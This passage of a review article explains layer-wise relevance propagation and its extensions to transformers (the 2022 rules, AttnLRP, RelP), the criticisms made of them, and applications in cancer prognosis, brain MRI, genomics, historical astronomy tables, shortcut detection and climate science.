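In CRP's main experiments, Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept, although they accept that a concept may be spread over several channels. To handle such concepts, Pattarawat Chormai, Jan Herrmann, Müller and Montavon introduced disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). DRSA looks for directions in a layer, meaning combinations of channels, that carry a lot of relevance.

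Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 when an image contains stripes, and the output is three times the first plus the second, or 8. Scoring the channels separately would give 6 and 2, as if there were two concepts. A direction that combines the channels equally would score 8, and one that measures their difference would score 0, so DRSA would identify one concept. DRSA's disadvantage is that it must first learn its directions from data, while CRP uses the existing channels.

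### Why do transformers break conservation?

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In its attention layers, each token receives information from other tokens. Each layer compares the tokens to compute attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and uses these weights to average the tokens' values.

The problem arises because the weights and the values both depend on the input. For example, one term of the average might be an attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 4, which gives 2. If we apply the basic LRP rule to each factor while treating the other as fixed, each factor receives a relevance of 2, so the total doubles to 4.

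Ali, Schnake and colleagues analysed this problem in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) using gradient times input, which can be read as a simple form of LRP. They showed that attention makes the total relevance too large or too small, depending on how the comparison scores vary with the token values. The explanation therefore gives too much weight to some attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and too little to others.

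Layer normalization is worse. It subtracts the average from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε added to the variance for stability. Gradient times input lets through only this fraction of the relevance:

1 − variance / (variance + ε)

If the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance remains. After the activations are centred, doubling them all hardly changes the output, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

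The 2022 solution treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants while computing the explanation. Each layer then becomes linear, and the basic LRP rule works again. Programmers only have to block the gradient at these two places and compute gradient times input, so the method is at least as fast as the one it replaces.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. They started with an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the right answer. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the score rose from 0.847 for plain gradient times input to 0.908 with both rules. The attention rule alone reached 0.855 and the normalization rule alone reached 0.907, so most of the improvement came from the normalization rule, which nobody has seriously disputed since.

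Ameen Ali of Tel Aviv University was first author, followed by Schnake, Eberle, Montavon, Müller and Lior Wolf. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) trace the attention rule to earlier work on LRP for recurrent networks, which Montavon co-wrote with Leila Arras and others. They also note that the early code for the 2022 rules left out part of the transformer. The first complete implementation they know of came from Eberle and co-authors in 2023.

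### AttnLRP

If LRP treats the attention weights as constants, they get no relevance, so the explanation shows which values the model used but not why it attended to those tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore sends relevance through the weights as well. All seven authors are at HHI.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For the product 0.5 × 4, the options are:

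| Rule | Attention weight (0.5) | Value (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for both factors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022 rules | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The relevance given to the weights then has to pass back through the softmax, the function that turns comparison scores x_i into attention weights s_i. AttnLRP uses this rule:

R(x_i) = x_i × (R_i − s_i × total relevance of the weights)

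For example, comparison scores of 1.1 and 0 give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 1.1 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.27, and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to the relevance that a bias absorbs, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. Earlier attempts to enforce strict conservation here worked badly. In one example, the scores grew to around 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

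AttnLRP keeps the 2022 normalization rule and derives both it and its own new rules from deep Taylor decomposition. For the softmax, it expands around the actual input and lets a bias absorb the remainder, whereas for normalization it expands around zero and allows no such loss. These choices are sensible, but Sixt and Landgraf objected to the original theory for depending on choices of this kind.

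### How much better is it?

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness on LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by applying pixel-flipping to tokens. They did this once starting from the least relevant token and once from the most relevant, then measured the area between the two curves. They also asked Mixtral 8x7b questions about a passage and checked whether the most relevant token was part of the correct answer.

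| Test | 2022 rules | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2, next word in Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral, top token is in the answer | 50% | 96% |

The Mixtral test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model may also use other parts of the passage. It also shows a smaller advantage over the 2022 attention rule than it seems to. Replacing that rule raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent, and the remaining 26 points came from new rules for other parts of Mixtral, including the unit that chooses which sub-networks process each token. Ali and colleagues had not discussed those parts, so the HHI team had to extend the 2022 approach to them for the comparison.

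On an image transformer, the attention rules made little difference. When the HHI team used the gamma rule in the linear layers, the 2022 method scored 6.06 and AttnLRP scored 6.19. With the epsilon rule, the 2022 method scored 2.53.

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for every token, so a text of 4,096 tokens requires 4,096 passes. But AttnLRP needs more memory. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 and the longest texts, it exceeded the 160 gigabytes on the team's four graphics processors, while a token-removal method still ran.

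AttnLRP also gives relevance scores to neurons inside the model, which brings the CRP idea to language. In the small model Phi-1.5, the team found that a neuron linked to cold places helped complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but amplifying a neuron that promotes words about sweets would probably have this effect on many prompts.

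### Beyond attention

In *MambaLRP* (2024), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Montavon, Müller and Eberle extended the approach to Mamba, a language model architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They again looked for the components that break conservation and changed how relevance passes through them.

Rezaei Jafari and Eberle then worked with Ashkan Khakzar and Neel Nanda on RelP (2025), without Montavon. RelP helps researchers find the internal parts of a language model that produce a certain behaviour. The direct method, which is slow, is to replace one activation at a time with its value from another prompt and see how the output changes. A faster approximation uses gradients, and RelP replaces these with LRP's coefficients. Arras and colleagues had suggested early in 2025 that methods like LRP might do better than gradients at this.

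### Do the claims hold up?

Arras and colleagues, who are also at HHI, compared the 2022 rules with AttnLRP on about 29,000 examples of English grammar. A model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and a good explanation should highlight the verb's subject. They also tested ALTI-Logit, a competing method that splits the output into contributions from layers and tokens. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

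| Model | 2022 rules | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% | not tested |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69.0% | 88.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.7% | 88.5% | 61.4% |

AttnLRP is clearly the best of the three on Llama but comes last on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference. AttnLRP's rules also help with Llama's extra multiplications outside the attention layers, but AttnLRP still beats the 2022 rules on BERT, which doesn't have those multiplications. It therefore makes sense to test both sets of rules on a new model.

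*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identified a problem with AttnLRP's equal split, which can give the same function different explanations depending on how it is programmed. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4.

This matters less in a standard transformer than the example suggests, because the softmax sits between the two multiplications in attention, so they can't simply be regrouped. You and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network without a softmax. AttnLRP's general rule for products would also assign 8 to each number if one treated the multiplication as a single step.

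They also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. On BERT, the 2022 rules matched these scores better, even though AttnLRP does better in tests that remove many tokens one after another. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

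Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. In the product above, removing any one number reduces the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72, and no method that conserves relevance could match them. In a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", removing one word may change very little because the other remains. The result supports the idea that the two tests measure different things more than it supports the 2022 rules.

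Another criticism concerns word order. Transformers need positional encodings to represent where each token is, and some models add this information inside every attention layer. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Yarden Bakish, Itamar Zimerman, Hila Chefer and Wolf argued that existing LRP methods ignore position's share of the relevance, and they proposed assigning relevance to pairs of tokens and positions instead. Wolf had also co-written the 2022 rules, whose conservation test treated each token and its position as one input.

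All these methods require someone to write new rules when the architecture changes. DynamicLRP (2025) is meant to avoid this by applying LRP to basic operations such as addition and multiplication, which nearly all networks share. That should make LRP easier to use on new models, but DynamicLRP still needs a rule for dividing relevance between the factors of a product.

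## How widely is LRP cited and used in medicine and the sciences?

LRP is one of the best-known methods in XAI, though not the most popular. The 2015 paper has thousands of citations on Google Scholar, while the papers that introduced Grad-CAM and SHAP have tens of thousands each. Adding the citations of deep Taylor decomposition, the tutorial and the 2019 overview would count many articles more than once, because articles often cite several of these papers together. Montavon's personal total isn't a good substitute either, because it includes work unrelated to LRP.

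Citations are also a poor measure of use. A survey that mentions LRP in one line adds as much to the count as a study that applies it to data from thousands of patients. The economics index CitEc lists papers on supply chains and algorithmic trading among those that cite Bach and colleagues, but we can't tell from the citations alone whether any of them used LRP.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies in which software analysed digitised tissue slides. It places LRP in the same family as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The survey covers a single specialty, so it can't show how common LRP is across medicine. Individual studies are better evidence of how people use LRP, and many of the most detailed ones have authors from the Berlin groups.

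### Predicting how cancer patients will do

*Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025) used LRP to explain predictions for 15,726 patients with 38 types of cancer, all of whom had received drug treatment at University Hospital Essen. Montavon is third of the paper's 38 authors. Müller and Klauschen are also authors, so half of the original LRP team took part.

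The researchers gave a neural network 350 variables about each patient, including blood tests, other illnesses, tumour mutations and the amounts of muscle and fat visible on CT scans. The network predicted each patient's risk of dying, and a second network predicted the time until the next treatment. LRP then divided the predicted risk among the variables, giving positive scores to those that raised it and negative scores to those that lowered it.

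Hospital records have many gaps, so the team replaced each value x that could be missing with the pair (x, 1 − x), and used (0, 0) when there was no value. Under LRP's usual rules, an input of zero contributes nothing and gets no relevance, so LRP can't assign any of the risk to a missing test. A real measurement of zero becomes (0, 1), which can still receive relevance.

The team measured accuracy with the concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of risk. Guessing gives 0.5. The survival network scored 0.762 overall and did better than the scores doctors commonly use:

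| Compared with | Neural network | Existing score or simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer stage | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| General fitness (ECOG) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Other illnesses (Charlson index) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Modified Glasgow prognostic score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Statistical model with ten variables | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The network's own score varies because each comparison includes only patients with the necessary data. The last row is the fairest comparison, since a network with 350 variables should beat a score based on one or two. The improvement there is much smaller, but still useful.

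According to LRP, 114 of the 350 variables accounted for 90 per cent of the network's decisions. The most important was C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, followed by the thyroid hormone fT3. Keyl and colleagues suggest that fT3 may matter more for prognosis than doctors recognise. But severe illness can itself lower fT3, so a low level could be a good warning sign without being worth treating.

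A variable's importance also depended on the rest of the patient's record. Of 8,294 pairs of variables, 1,373 showed a significant interaction. For example, high C-reactive protein raised the predicted risk more when the patient had few platelets. In one patient with high C-reactive protein but many platelets and low blood urea nitrogen, the protein did not raise the predicted risk.

To check the results, the researchers applied the same approach to 3,288 people with lung cancer in a US database from the company Flatiron Health. The variables' average effects correlated closely with those from Essen (0.9), but their interactions less so (0.59). The check covered one type of cancer and only 18 variables, so most of the findings still need outside confirmation.

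LRP's average effects also agreed with those of a Cox model, the standard statistical method for survival data, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the Essen variables. This is reassuring, but it also means a much simpler method already finds most of the average effects. LRP's main advantage here is that it can show how the same test result affects two patients differently, though these individual differences are harder to verify.

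Two follow-up projects appeared in 2026, both with Montavon as a co-author. In *Explainable AI Predicts Hematoxicity from Cancer Treatment Using Multimodal Real-World Data*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 14,596 patients would develop low blood counts after treatment with any of 89 drugs. The model's median AUROC for severe anaemia was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team validated the model on 2,768 other people with lung cancer. The abstract describes the method only as "explainable artificial intelligence".

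The other project extends the 2025 study from a patient's condition before treatment to the whole course of treatment. BIFOLD lists it as *An explainable transformer model learning from entire treatment timelines...*, dated 27 July 2026. Its title does not mention an attribution method either. The 2025 study used LRP, but that is not enough to count these projects as uses of it.

### A relevance score is not a cause

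The Essen study shows how relevance can mislead. LRP showed that a record of gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, contributed to the network's prediction of a better prognosis. Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to record such a minor illness when the patient has no acute, life-threatening problem. The network may have learned a real pattern in hospital records, and LRP may have identified it correctly, but gastritis itself does not help people survive cancer.

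The same problem affects the scores for treatments. Doctors choose drugs according to how ill a patient is, so a drug given mainly to fitter patients can look beneficial even if it does nothing. Keyl and colleagues therefore say that their approach will not replace randomised trials, but that it may suggest what to test in them.

Innani and colleagues distinguish two standards for explanations in pathology. The first, causal validity, means that the highlighted feature influences the model. Researchers can test this by covering part of a tissue image and checking whether the prediction changes. The second, causability, means that the explanation helps a pathologist form a useful medical understanding. A heatmap that highlights the slide's edge could be causally valid without helping the pathologist.

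Even an explanation that meets both standards does not establish what causes the disease. A model might recognise a cancer from a tissue change that the cancer produced. An explanation highlighting that change would make sense to the pathologist, and removing the change from the image would alter the prediction, but preventing the change in the patient might not prevent the cancer.

Innani and colleagues also warn that LRP's results depend on the propagation rule, and they ask authors to report which one they used. As the worked neuron example showed, changing the rule can change whether an input counts for or against the answer. Innani and colleagues add that methods in this family are sensitive to differences between scanners, stains and hospitals. A heatmap that looks convincing at one hospital therefore needs checking at another.

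Experts still disagree about whether doctors need explanations at all. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that recommended explainability for AI-based biomarkers but did not consider it essential. The panel did consider good performance and the ability to work on new patients essential. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are most valuable early in a tool's adoption and in high-stakes decisions.

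No trial appears to have shown that patients do better when their doctors see LRP explanations. The Essen study used existing records, so it couldn't test this. A trial would have to compare doctors who see the prediction and its explanation with doctors who see only the prediction, because otherwise any benefit could come from the prediction alone.

### Brain scans

Researchers have also used CRP, which separates a heatmap into the concepts a network has learned, in brain imaging. In *Explainable Concept Mappings of MRI* (2024), Christian Tinauer of the Medical University of Graz and colleagues, including Achtibat, Lapuschkin and Samek, trained a network to distinguish 117 people with Alzheimer's disease from 219 healthy people. They used a type of MRI scan that is sensitive to iron in the brain.

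The most relevant concepts were mainly in and around the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The researchers found that this agreed with a conventional analysis of separate brain regions and with earlier studies of brain tissue. This agreement makes it more likely that the network had learned something about the disease, but it is weaker evidence than a test that changes the scans.

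The Graz group ran such a test in a 2025 study, *Skull-Stripping Induces Shortcut Learning in MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification*. They used 990 ordinary MRI scans and reduced some to two brightness levels, which removed most of the texture inside the brain. Networks trained on these images were about as accurate as networks trained on the others. LRP showed that the networks relied heavily on the outline of the brain, which becomes much clearer when software removes the skull from the image.

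The outline is somewhat informative because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. But it also depends partly on how the software removes the skull from the scan, so a different program could produce a different outline. A network can therefore be accurate and base its predictions on the brain while missing the subtler signs of disease that its users hoped it would detect.

### DNA and old astronomy books

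*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, which combines CRP with statistical tests to find which of a network's many internal units are worth studying. Researchers need this for DNA because a heatmap over a string of DNA letters, unlike one over an image, usually doesn't show anything people can recognise. The paper's researchers work at the Max Delbrück Center, Humboldt-Universität, HHI and other Berlin institutions.

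They applied it to a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. CRP gives each unit a relevance score for each cell type. CUTTIE groups units with similar scores into a tree, with the whole layer at the top and single units at the bottom. It then tests whether a group's scores add information about the measured differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. If a group passes, CUTTIE tests the smaller groups inside it.

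Testing many groups would normally produce some false findings by chance. CUTTIE therefore adjusts the p-value for the size of each group:

adjusted p = p × (units in the layer / units in the group)

In a layer of 100 units, with a threshold of 0.05, a group of 20 needs a p-value of 0.01 or less to pass, while a single unit needs 0.0005 or less. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of any false finding in the layer is at most 5 per cent. The tree helps because several units often carry almost the same information. Each may fail on its own because the others can replace it, but the group can still pass.

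The selected units matched known motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise, and earlier studies had found these motifs active in the same cell types. But the 5 per cent guarantee applies only to the link between the units and the measurements. Researchers decide which motif a unit detects in a separate step, and they can check only a limited number of motifs against databases.

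LRP has also been useful in history. In *Historical Insights at Scale* (2024), Eberle, Montavon, Müller, the historian Matteo Valleriani and others analysed 359 editions of astronomy textbooks from 1472 to 1650, about 76,000 pages in all. The books contain so many numerical tables that comparing them all by hand would take far too long.

The team used a network that recognises pairs of neighbouring digits and compares tables by the pairs they contain. They used BiLRP, which explains why two items count as similar, to check that matching tables shared the same numbers and not just the same layout. The comparisons suggested that astronomy teaching became more uniform across Europe, and the historians examined particular cases to work out why. They still needed other historical evidence, because two similar tables don't show who copied whom.

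### Can LRP find and fix shortcuts?

In most of these studies, experts knew enough to judge the explanations. Finding an unknown shortcut in a large dataset is harder, because it is impractical to inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Montavon and others introduced in their 2019 Clever Hans paper, groups similar LRP heatmaps together. A person can then check a few examples from each group and decide whether the model is using a shortcut.

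In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender of TU Berlin's machine learning group tested whether SpRAy works well enough to repair a model. They trained image classifiers on small datasets in which a misleading feature almost always accompanied one class, then applied five correction methods.

Four of the methods need labels showing which images contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender ran each of them twice, once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. If 98 of 100 horse pictures have a source tag, the other two are the most useful for teaching the network to recognise horses without the tag, but two heatmaps are hardly enough for SpRAy to identify as a group.

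The lack of such images also made it hard to choose the best settings for a correction method. If the validation images contain the same shortcut, a model that relies on it will seem to perform very well. Earlier studies often avoided this problem by validating on many unusual examples, which people working with scarce medical data may not have.

Methods based on XAI generally did better than the two that weren't. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data so that the shortcut stops working. It is the only method that needs no group labels. It uses counterfactual images instead of LRP heatmaps, so the study supports XAI for repairing models more than it supports LRP. Bender was first author of the paper that introduced the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

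### Use outside Berlin

Climate science offers clearer evidence of independent adoption. In 2020 Benjamin Toms, Elizabeth Barnes and Imme Ebert-Uphoff at Colorado State University published *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*. They trained a network to distinguish El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a Pacific climate cycle, using maps of sea surface temperature. LRP highlighted the tropical Pacific. This was a sensible first test because scientists already knew the pattern was strongest there.

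Antonios Mamalakis later worked with Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff on artificial climate data for which they could calculate the correct attributions. Comparing LRP's results with these, they found that its positive-only rule could not separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, while the basic rule could. Innani and colleagues are concerned about the same dependence on the rule in pathology.

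Free software has made LRP much easier to use outside the groups that developed it. Zennit applies LRP to networks built with the common library PyTorch. Christopher Anders, David Neumann, Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin wrote the 2021 paper on it. LXT, from the HHI team that developed AttnLRP, applies LRP to transformers. Montavon co-wrote the paper on an earlier toolbox, iNNvestigate.
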